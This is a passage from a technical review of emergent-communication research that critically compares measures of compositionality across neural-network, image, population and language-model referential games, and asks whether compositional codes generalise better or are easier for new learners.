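Many pairs in the 2020 main game generalised almost perfectly after training on 90 per cent of the possible inputs. They can have had little co-adaptation overfitting, yet their languages differed widely in compositionality. Overfitting is a good explanation of why pairs fail when they see a tiny part of the input space, but it can't explain why these pairs could succeed with an entangled code.

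The scores are hard to compare directly because Rita and colleagues count correct attributes rather than correct objects. If errors on the six attributes were independent, a score of 0.58 would mean getting all six right about 4 per cent of the time, and 0.95 would mean about 74 per cent.

#### Photographs

The researchers also ran the picking game with photographs, using faces from the CelebA collection and everyday pictures from ImageNet. The receiver had to find the right picture among 1,000. Continuously trained receivers already scored 0.94 and 0.96 with the full training sets, so they also ran the game with a twentieth and a hundredth of the training pictures.

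| Pictures | Share used for training | Generalisation, continuous | Generalisation, early stopping | Topographic similarity, continuous | Topographic similarity, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1/20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| CelebA | 1/100 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | 1/20 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 1/100 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Generalisation improved in every case, but topographic similarity changed by no more than the spread between runs. Rita and colleagues measured the difference between two pictures by comparing a pretrained image network's outputs for them. Using CelebA's list of facial attributes instead gave the same result, and topographic similarity stayed at around 0.13 to 0.15 however the receiver was trained.

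They conclude that topographic similarity fails to capture the structure of languages about images. That may be right, but the result fits equally well with the explanation that less overfitting improves generalisation without making the language more compositional. Choosing between the two explanations would require another measure of structure.

### Languages with synonyms and free word order

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that the usual measures of compositionality are flawed because they give lower scores to languages with synonyms or free word order. In their view, emergent languages are compositional but vary in such ways, as natural languages do.

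A small example partly supports the complaint. It gives every colour and shape in the compositional language for boxes and circles two interchangeable letters. In the first position, a or c means blue and b or d means red. In the second, a or c means box and b or d means circle. Each letter in a given position still has one meaning, whatever letter is beside it. But if the sender chooses between synonyms at random, the messages for two blue objects will often begin with different letters. Topographic similarity then falls from 1 to about 0.5, and positional disentanglement from 1 to 0.5.

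*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) had already noted this problem with context independence, another common score, which penalises networks for using several symbols for one concept. Conklin and Smith go further and measure four kinds of variation separately.

| Kind of variation | Example in natural language | What it looks like in an emergent language |
|---|---|---|
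| Synonymy | "loves", "adores" and "fancies" mean much the same | Several symbols in a position stand for one value |
| Homonymy | "bank" can be a financial institution or the side of a river | One symbol in a position stands for several values |
| Word-order freedom | Basque allows the verb before or after the object | The same attribute appears in different positions |
| Entanglement | "went" expresses going and past tense in one form | One position carries more than one attribute |

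All four scores run from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for one that varies as much as possible. They all start from a table of how often each symbol appears in each position, given one value of one attribute. The calculation then goes as follows:

- For **synonymy**, take a value such as "blue" and find the position where the symbol varies least when the object is blue. The score is the entropy of the symbol in that position, divided by the entropy it would have if every symbol were equally likely. Average this over all values and attributes.
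- For **homonymy**, do the same in the other direction. Take a symbol, and measure how uncertain the value is once the symbol is known.
- For **word-order freedom**, first average the entropy in each position over all the values of an attribute, then take the lowest of these averages. If every colour appears in the first position, that position will have a low average. If blue appears first and red last, no position will.
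- For **entanglement**, compare the averages for two attributes position by position. If the positions that vary least for colour are also the ones that vary least for shape, the two attributes are sharing positions and the score is high.

The word-order freedom score can never be lower than the synonymy score, because the minimum of an average is at least as high as the average of the minimums. The difference between the two scores shows whether word order is actually free.

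#### The experiment

Conklin and Smith trained new pairs in a game similar to the 2020 one, though Galke and Raviv describe the work as a reanalysis of the 2020 setting. The inputs were short sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", with a subject, a verb and an object. Each of the three could take 25 values, which gives 15,625 possible sentences. Messages had up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 26.

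They held out 10 per cent of the sentences at random and another 20 per cent with a procedure that makes the combinations in the test set as different as possible from those in training. They used this harder test partly to leave more room for differences between runs, because pairs often get nearly every randomly held-out input right.

The researchers trained 20 pairs at each of three network sizes, with hidden layers of 250, 500 and 800 units. The table gives averages at the point in training where each pair did best on the harder test. It also includes two reference languages that they wrote.

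| Language | Random test | Harder test | Synonymy | Homonymy | Word-order freedom | Entanglement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reference | – | – | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Random reference | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small networks | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Medium networks | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
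| Large networks | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

All the languages generalised well, and all varied much less than a random code but much more than a regular one. Even the small networks' language with the freest word order usually put the verb at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end, though individual words sometimes broke the pattern. The tiny gap between the freedom and synonymy scores in every row is further evidence that the values of an attribute mostly shared a position, so the languages had little free word order beyond what their variable symbols produced.

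Larger networks developed more variable languages. Across the runs, network size correlated with each kind of variation at between 0.67 and 0.69, though most of the difference was between the large networks and the two smaller sizes. Conklin and Smith compare this with research on people, in which limited memory seems to make learners regularise a language because they can't store rare forms. The result also fits Resnick and colleagues' finding that compositional codes need less capacity.

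More regular languages did not generalise better, however. Network size did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the harder test, and the small networks, which had the most regular languages, had the lowest average accuracy. Their results also varied most from run to run.

#### When the correlation appears

The researchers then tracked regularity and accuracy through training, fitting a statistical model to 100 epochs at a time. Regularity strongly predicted accuracy on the harder test early on, but the link later faded. They conclude that a language has to become regular enough for the task, and that further regularity adds little.

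Galke and Raviv say this shows that a fault in topographic similarity caused the missing correlation. The experiment does not support that claim, because topographic similarity and positional disentanglement followed the same pattern as the new measures, predicting accuracy early in training but not later. Chaabouni and colleagues had looked for a link at the end of training, when the new measures did not show one either. Galke and Raviv's review also gives homonyms as the example of what topographic similarity misses, but defines them as several forms with one meaning, which are synonyms.

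The early correlation could arise because regularity and accuracy both rise during training, without one causing the other, although the statistical model allows for a separate trend in each run. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, reprints the paper and also suggests in its appendix that regular languages may be easier for the receiver to learn early on. This suggestion is tentative because the receiver is learning a language that keeps changing. If it is right, the early correlation reflects the learning advantage found in frozen languages.

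A ceiling effect can't fully explain why the correlation later faded. Accuracy on the random test was around 97 per cent, which left little variation to explain. But the correlation also faded on the harder test, where the small networks got more than a quarter of the inputs wrong and differed considerably from one another.

### A definition that is hard to refute

Conklin and Smith count a language as compositional if it generalises, and Conklin's thesis uses the same definition. Under this definition, no experiment can find a language that generalises without being compositional. The 2020 finding then disappears because the meaning of "compositional" has changed.

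Chaabouni and colleagues had already objected to this usage. They write that testing whether a language handles new inputs gives no insight into how it does so. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and warns against treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

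The four variation scores don't settle the question because they can't distinguish a compositional language with variation from one with no consistent parts. The language with two interchangeable letters for every value scores 0.5 on synonymy, but so does the holistic example from the four-object world, which has one message per object and no synonyms. The holistic language gets this score because neither letter in its messages stands for colour, so the letters vary among objects of the same colour. Topographic similarity, despite its faults, does distinguish the two languages, scoring about 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

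In the 2020 experiments, a trained sender always gave the same input the same message when the researchers tested it. Its choice between synonyms for one attribute therefore had to depend on the other attribute, so variation that looks harmless carried information about the other attribute.

Chaabouni and colleagues dissected two languages. Their published percentages, entered into the entanglement formula, give about 0.04 for the partly entangled language and 0.86 for the highly entangled one. Conklin and Smith's account fits the partly entangled language very well, because the rest of the message resolves its ambiguities.

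The highly entangled language is harder to classify. Conklin and Smith accept that a language in which every position encoded every attribute would not be compositional, and this language comes close to that. Yet the pair that used it generalised almost perfectly, so it counts as compositional if generalisation is the test.

The measurements confirm that the language has some statistical regularity that a network could exploit and is not an arbitrary code, even though nobody has described a rule for it. Each position carries more than a third of the information needed to identify either attribute. In a random lookup table the figure would be about 13 per cent, and even that would arise because each value occurs only about 90 times in training.

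A wider definition would be more useful if researchers could check it without looking at generalisation. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) offers one way to do this, with an algorithm that splits messages into recurring pieces and finds what each piece means. The pieces tended to have one meaning each, which suggests a fair degree of compositionality, and many were longer than one symbol. This result had no obvious correlation with topographic similarity, which supports the complaint that topographic similarity misses structure.

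*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) studies languages developed by people and large language models. It reports topographic similarity alongside scores for synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom, so a low similarity score need not count against a language with flexible word order.

Perkins suggests separating two kinds of compositionality. "Human" compositionality is the kind people can recognise and use, which current measures implicitly test for. "Generalizable" compositionality is any structure that lets a learner handle new cases. Using both terms would preserve the 2020 finding and make it precise. The highly entangled code has generalizable compositionality, but researchers have found almost no human compositionality in it.

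### Whether the tests were too easy

Auersperger and Pecina attribute the missing correlation to the choice of test inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually test on a held-out random sample, and networks are known to do well on those. Auersperger and Pecina argue that compositionality should matter most when the learner meets a situation unlike its training, so its failure to correlate with success on a random sample isn't very informative. Their own test held back from training almost all the combinations that contained one rare value.

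They also question whether repeating an experiment with different random weights is enough to reveal a link. Repetition works only if some runs happen to produce languages compositional enough to affect generalisation, and standard recurrent networks are not known for producing or exploiting such languages. No run in the 2020 study came near full compositionality, so the study can't show how a fully compositional language would affect the pair using it.

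The researchers changed the networks to get more compositional languages. In the new design, each symbol has two vectors. The first determines which symbol the network attends to, and it passes through a recurrent layer that incorporates information from neighbouring symbols. The second supplies the content and doesn't depend on the neighbours. This design had already helped networks combine familiar commands in new ways on the SCAN benchmark.

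The researchers trained senders alone on their hand-written language, as they had trained receivers. Some symbols in the language appeared twice in a row, so the second attribute did not always begin in the same position. On inputs with the rare value, the modified senders produced 99 per cent of messages correctly and the standard senders 83 per cent, a much smaller gap than between the two kinds of receiver.

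The modified networks process the content of each symbol independently of its neighbours, which is close to what compositionality means. This makes it more plausible that the design produced both the successes in the full game and the more compositional languages, and it weakens Auersperger and Pecina's conclusion that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation.

Their result also depends on the measure of compositionality. The modified pairs' languages scored higher than the standard pairs' on positional disentanglement and topographic similarity, but much lower on bag-of-symbols disentanglement (0.11 against 0.67). A code that uses the same symbols for both attributes and separates them by position would produce this pattern. So "compositionality is necessary" holds here only for some kinds of compositionality.

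They accept Kharitonov and Baroni's argument that compositional codes have no advantage apart from the task, but add that real tasks are not arbitrary, because the same features of the world recur in many situations and matter for many purposes. They suggest that a language will have a word for water but not for water together with blowing wind, because the first is more useful. This is a plausible reason for compositional languages to be common among people, but the experiments don't test it, because their games have one fixed task and independent attributes.

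The modified pairs also did better on ordinary held-out inputs. Auersperger and Pecina had not expected this and acknowledge that it weakens their claim that tests on random inputs cannot detect compositionality. Shrinking the standard networks did not close the gap.

Their criticism does not affect the 2020 finding for the case it covered, new combinations of values that each occur often in training. Conklin and Smith's experiment provides some evidence on whether the missing correlation appears in a harder test. Their harder test also avoided a random sample, though without using rare values, and by the end of training the more regular languages did no better on it.

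## Whether the advantage holds for images, large populations and language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from small networks that receive an object as a list of separate attributes. Photographs don't come with such a list, real communities have more than two members, and large language models have learned human languages before they are given an artificial one. If the learning advantage is general, it should hold in all three cases.

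### Photographs and a thousand candidates

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test with photographs, which came from either ImageNet (1.4 million everyday pictures) or CelebA (200,000 celebrity faces). A pretrained image network turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers for the sender. The sender then wrote ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages. The receiver had to pick the photograph out of as many as 1,024, whereas earlier studies had rarely used more than a dozen distractors.

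Large differences in accuracy between pairs appeared only when the test had many candidates. Pairs trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 ImageNet candidates all scored above 99.7 per cent on new photographs when the test had 16 candidates. With 1,024 candidates, they scored 87.4, 93.3 and 96.1 per cent respectively.

Topographic similarity did not predict these differences. Its correlation with accuracy on new photographs was 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for CelebA, neither significant. Measuring the distance between faces by 40 human-labelled attributes, such as glasses or blond hair, did not help. The researchers suggest that senders may describe features nobody labelled, such as the shape of a forehead, or use synonyms. Similarly, Rita and colleagues later found that their image languages generalised better without gaining topographic similarity.

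The 2022 team therefore proposed a measure based on new learners, which they call ease and transfer learning. They freeze up to five senders from a run, take each sender's most probable message for every photograph, and train three new receivers on those messages for 10,000 steps. The new receivers do a different task from the original one, such as picking from more candidates, naming the person in the picture, listing facial attributes or redrawing the picture. The score is how fast and how well they learn. These are the averages for CelebA, in per cent except for topographic similarity:

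| Candidates when the language formed | Original pairs, new photographs | New receivers, picking | New receivers, naming the person | New receivers, attributes | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5 | 56.3 | 15.5 | 87.0 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 23.1 | 87.9 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 33.7 | 88.8 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 44.0 | 90.1 | 0.30 |

On every task, the new receivers' scores correlated above 0.90 with the original pairs' accuracy. Topographic similarity can't have predicted those scores well, because if one quantity correlates with accuracy at 0.90 and another at 0.08, the two can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.51. Average topographic similarity also stays around 0.3 while the new receivers' average scores climb.

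This seems to reverse the 2020 result, in which compositionality predicted how well new receivers did but not how well the original pairs did, but the two studies compared different things. The 2020 languages came from pairs that had mastered their training inputs, so they all conveyed roughly the same information and differed mainly in structure. The photograph languages differ in how much information they convey. A pair that only ever chooses among 16 faces can get by with a vague description, and a new receiver cannot recover details that the sender left out. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects the information in the messages, not their compositionality. The experiment did not vary the structure of the photograph languages while holding their information fixed, so it leaves open whether compositional ones are easier to learn.

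Another result suggests that these languages differ in more than their accuracy on familiar kinds of pictures. When the researchers tested pairs trained on ImageNet with pictures of faces, average accuracy fell from 96.0 to 36.7 per cent. Two of the pairs scored 27.9 and 68.5 per cent on faces, although their ImageNet scores were only 0.23 points apart. The cause could be their languages or the networks themselves.

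### Larger populations

In experiments with people, larger groups develop more systematic languages. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the same effect by training populations of 10 and 50 pairs, drawing partners at random at every step. They compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs, because ten separate pairs take as much computation as a population of ten.

Increasing the population size alone brought no consistent gain. On new faces, the best single pair scored 90.7 per cent, the populations of ten pairs 91.1 and the populations of 50 pairs 90.7. On ImageNet, the scores were 97.6, 95.8 and 95.3, in the same order. New receivers learned the populations' languages about faces better than a single pair's, but in the picking task they did better with the languages of ten pairs than with those of 50. There was no such benefit on ImageNet. Li and Bowling also found no gain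 from adding receivers, and *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about simply enlarging a community.

Imitation helped more. In the 2022 study, senders in a random group periodically learned to copy the messages of the group's most successful sender. With imitation, the populations of 50 pairs reached 92.8 per cent on faces, and new receivers learned the languages more easily when the task was picking. Imitation made no difference when the task was classifying ImageNet pictures.

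Toquebiau and colleagues made imitation part of every interaction and scaled their two-way populations from 10 agents to 100 and 1,000, keeping the number of interactions per agent the same. The probability that two agents used the same symbol for the same scene was 91.2, 91.6 and 92.0 per cent respectively, while success in the game fell from 99.0 to 95.9 per cent. A thousand networks can therefore share one code, but each message was a single symbol, so the code could not be compositional.

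*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes a clearer benefit from larger groups, in a game where agents communicate by sketching. Agents from separately trained groups had to identify each other's drawings among ten candidates without having practised together. They succeeded more often as the groups grew, and the sketches of different groups became more alike. But a sketch can resemble its subject, which gives separate groups a way to converge that arbitrary symbols lack. The agents also did not learn during the test, so their success shows how well they could understand unfamiliar drawings, not how easily they could learn them.

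### Language models that develop or pass on a code

Large language models can play the same games without any change to their weights, because they can learn an artificial language from examples in a prompt. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef gave pairs of Llama 3 70B agents an unstructured artificial language and had them use it to pick out objects. The labels for the objects became more structured as the pairs communicated.

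The team also ran six chains of eight generations, in which each generation learned the labels of the one before. This part of the study did measure learnability, and later generations reproduced the labels more accurately. But the vocabularies also became ambiguous, with one label covering several objects. People in Kirby's unfiltered chains also made their languages easier to learn by losing words. The rise in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to structure, because a language with fewer labels is easier to reproduce even if the labels have no parts.

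In 2025, *Shaping Shared Languages* continued this line of work by comparing pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked. The models' languages differed subtly from the people's, and the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones. The comparison shows that slightly different languages suit models and people, which matters if researchers use models as stand-ins for human learners. It covers only the languages the pairs ended up with, so it doesn't show which of them a newcomer would learn faster.

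#### Memory and structure

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, asked how the outcome depends on what the agents can remember. Two copies of the model gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. The sender described one of four candidates in a fixed number of letters, and the receiver guessed, so chance was 25 per cent. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds in its prompt. Some also had one of four kinds of longer memory:

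- a public board, on which the program listed the messages that had worked
- a private notebook of up to 150 words, which the agent rewrote after each round
- a private list of ten slots, which the agent edited one entry at a time
- the same list with a general note added

These are averages over the last 50 rounds of three runs, with three-letter messages from an alphabet of three letters. The last column is the share of objects whose usual message also stood for another object.

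| Memory | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Objects sharing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public board | 0.83 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Last 20 rounds only | 0.66 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook | 0.65 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list | 0.53 | 0.18 | 63% |
| Private list and note | 0.46 | 0.12 | 46% |

The most successful agents had no measurable structure in their code, and the most structured code was also the most ambiguous. The colour-only language in the miniature world was also structured but ambiguous.

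Talebirad and colleagues then tested eight message formats, with 4 to 125 possible messages, and concluded that topographic similarity did not track accuracy. In their published figures, the correlation between the two across formats is about −0.13 for agents with a notebook and 0.69 for agents without one. With one run per format, neither correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level, but there may be a link for agents without a notebook that the experiment was too small to establish.

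Most agents treated each message as a name for a whole object. The clearest exception was a sender that assigned letters to colours, shapes and one size in its notebook. Its receiver still kept a list of whole messages, and the pair got 88 per cent right.

The set-up gave the agents little reason to develop a compositional code. Such a code for these objects has six parts, against eight entries in a full list, so it saves far less than in the 2020 game. A ten-slot list or a 150-word notebook has room for all eight objects. The sender's instructions also told it to give different objects distinct codes and to reuse the same code for the same object, and a lookup table does both. No new agent had to learn a finished code, so the study measured only success and the structure of the codes.

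### Why learning from a prompt is a different test

A freshly initialised receiver starts with no information about languages, so if it learns one code faster than another, the difference must come from the code, the architecture, the training procedure and how the researchers present the inputs.

A pretrained model such as GPT-3.5, which Galke and colleagues tested, may favour compositional languages because it recognises a familiar pattern. Its results can show that these languages suit a learner that already knows other compositional languages, but not why they would be easier without that knowledge.

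Ease of learning also means something different for language models. A network in training has to store the language in its weights, but a model with the vocabulary in its prompt only has to copy the right label. It has difficulty only when examples drop out of the prompt or when it has to label something new. In Talebirad and colleagues' game with 64 possible messages, agents without a notebook did no better with 40 past rounds in view than with 20, but agents with a notebook reached 94 per cent with only ten. The agents seem to have been limited by the difficulty of keeping a convention stable, not by the number of examples.

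When the agents are language models, new learners are also less independent of earlier ones. A fresh receiver has its own random weights, but a second copy of the same language model has the same weights as the first, even if its prompt is empty. A code that happens to suit those weights will be easy for every copy to learn, whether or not it would be easy for another model. A stricter test would have a different model learn the finished code.

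The model's inputs were also no harder than the small networks'. Talebirad and colleagues described each object in words, with its colour, shape and size already separate, so both received the same kind of attribute list.

### Codes that are compositional by design

Two recent systems score much higher on compositionality than any language in the 2020 study, so they could show whether the advantage keeps growing as languages approach full compositionality.

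Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) trained agents in two steps in *CTD* ("composition through decomposition"). In the first, the sender saw several objects that shared exactly one attribute value, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and the agents built a codebook with one entry per value. In the second, the sender described objects by combining entries from the codebook. The agents were then tested on combinations that had not occurred in training, and the next table gives the share of tests in which they found the right objects.

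| Inputs | Second step only | Both steps | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attributes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

With attribute lists, the agents that had learned only single values could describe new combinations of five values without further training. Their language scored 0.98 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement but only 0.05 on positional disentanglement, because the order of its symbols carried no meaning.

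The QR codes encode the same kind of attribute lists as the first row. Agents that skipped the first step got 98 per cent of new cases right with a language that scored almost zero on both disentanglement measures. They could presumably tell the codes apart without working out the attributes behind them. This repeats, with images, the 2020 finding that pairs can generalise without compositional languages.

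Carmeli and colleagues supplied much of the structure themselves. They chose which attribute each group of objects shared, and matched the vocabulary size to the number of values and the message length to the number of attributes. They tested the sender and receiver that had trained together, so their results concern generalisation rather than how quickly a new learner would pick up the language.

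#### Several senders, each with part of the scene

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, by Tomek Kaszyński, comes closer to a test of new learners. In the basic version of the elasticity-and-friction game, one sender watches each video and sends two symbols. Just over half of the 80 runs produced a fairly compositional code, and accuracy on new combinations averaged 76.7 per cent. Kaszyński then split each video among four senders, each of which saw two of the eight frames and sent two symbols. All 80 runs scored about 0.999 on positional disentanglement, and average accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent.

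Kaszyński attributes the change to having several senders rather than to the extra symbols, because a single sender with four symbols produced a compositional code in only 35 per cent of runs. But four senders with two symbols each send eight symbols in total, twice as many as this control. The control was also less often compositional than the basic version, yet its accuracy on new combinations was higher, at 87.1 per cent.

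The score of 0.999 isn't directly comparable with the 2020 scores either, because Kaszyński divides by the information the symbol carries about its leading attribute instead of by the symbol's entropy. A symbol that reveals a little about friction and nothing about elasticity therefore scores close to 1 on Kaszyński's version and close to 0 on the original.

Kaszyński also compared new receivers with sender-receiver pairs that trained from the start on whether one ball's elasticity exceeds another's friction. With messages from a frozen compositional sender, the new receivers got 93.8 per cent of new combinations right. The pairs got 92.2 per cent with two-symbol messages and 87.5 per cent with single symbols. The comparison lacked a frozen sender with a non-compositional code, which would show whether the new receivers did well because the messages were compositional.

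In another task, new receivers had to name a ball's elasticity level from one message. They got 23 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Kaszyński concludes that the messages convey comparisons rather than absolute values. That is hard to accept, because each sender sees only one ball and has nothing to compare it with. The receivers' low accuracy may have more to do with how they were trained.

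With real footage of falling objects, splitting the video among more senders made compositional codes more common but barely improved accuracy. The share of runs with a fairly compositional code rose from 20 per cent with one sender to 90 per cent with four, while accuracy at comparing both mass and bounciness rose only from 50.8 to 52.8 per cent.

### Beyond lists of independent attributes

In most of these games, a learner has to recombine attributes that vary independently, but real features are often correlated. In CelebA, Toquebiau and colleagues found one symbol associated with faces that tended to be smiling, young and blond, and another associated with older men with grey hair. When features occur together like this, a single symbol for the combination can be more useful than one symbol for each feature.

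Categories are different again, because there may be nothing to recombine. Kaszyński trained agents to communicate about 80 kinds of object in photographs and tested them on 20 new kinds. The agents picked the right one of five candidates 27.5 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 20 per cent expected by chance. Comparing image features without any messages gave 50.2 per cent. The agents had learned a code for each kind of object, and these codes did not help with new kinds.

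Communicating about numbers requires a learner to generalise beyond the values it has seen. *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a sender sees objects alone or in rows and columns and describes them in at most eight characters, using three letters, three digits, a plus sign and an asterisk. The receiver picks one of four pictures, and the test includes new kinds of object and larger numbers. Ten pairs of people got 87 per cent right, and the best network trained from scratch got 72. The people had a considerable head start, since they already knew arithmetic and Cooper and Cooper had chosen the characters to help them. The benchmark excludes pretrained language models, and it does not measure how structured the codes are or how easily a new learner acquires them.

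Words like "all" and "at least three" don't name attributes of an object. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews work on why such words tend to be monotone. "At least three balls are red" stays true if more balls turn red, whereas "an even number of balls are red" may not. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik passed randomly generated meanings through 300 generations of small networks, and the meanings became more monotone. A learning bias can therefore shape meanings that aren't attribute lists, although this result concerns single words, not how words combine. *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) studies combination in number words, which people build by reusing smaller numbers inside larger ones.

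Three abilities that people usually associate with compositional generalisation are almost absent from these games. The first is nesting a phrase inside another of the same kind, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish". The second is applying one word's meaning to another's, as in "not red". A language with a word for "not" would use the symbol for "red" in messages about objects that aren't red, so it would fail these experiments' definition of compositionality and get lower disentanglement scores. The third is producing longer outputs than any in training, which Hupkes and colleagues test separately from recombining known parts. A receiver that always names two attributes never has to produce a longer output.

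The attribute games can also be solved by a simpler method than these abilities require. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory implies that a receiver can decode a compositional message about colour and shape by adding up what each symbol contributes. Adding doesn't work for "not red" or for nested phrases, because what one word contributes depends on the words around it.
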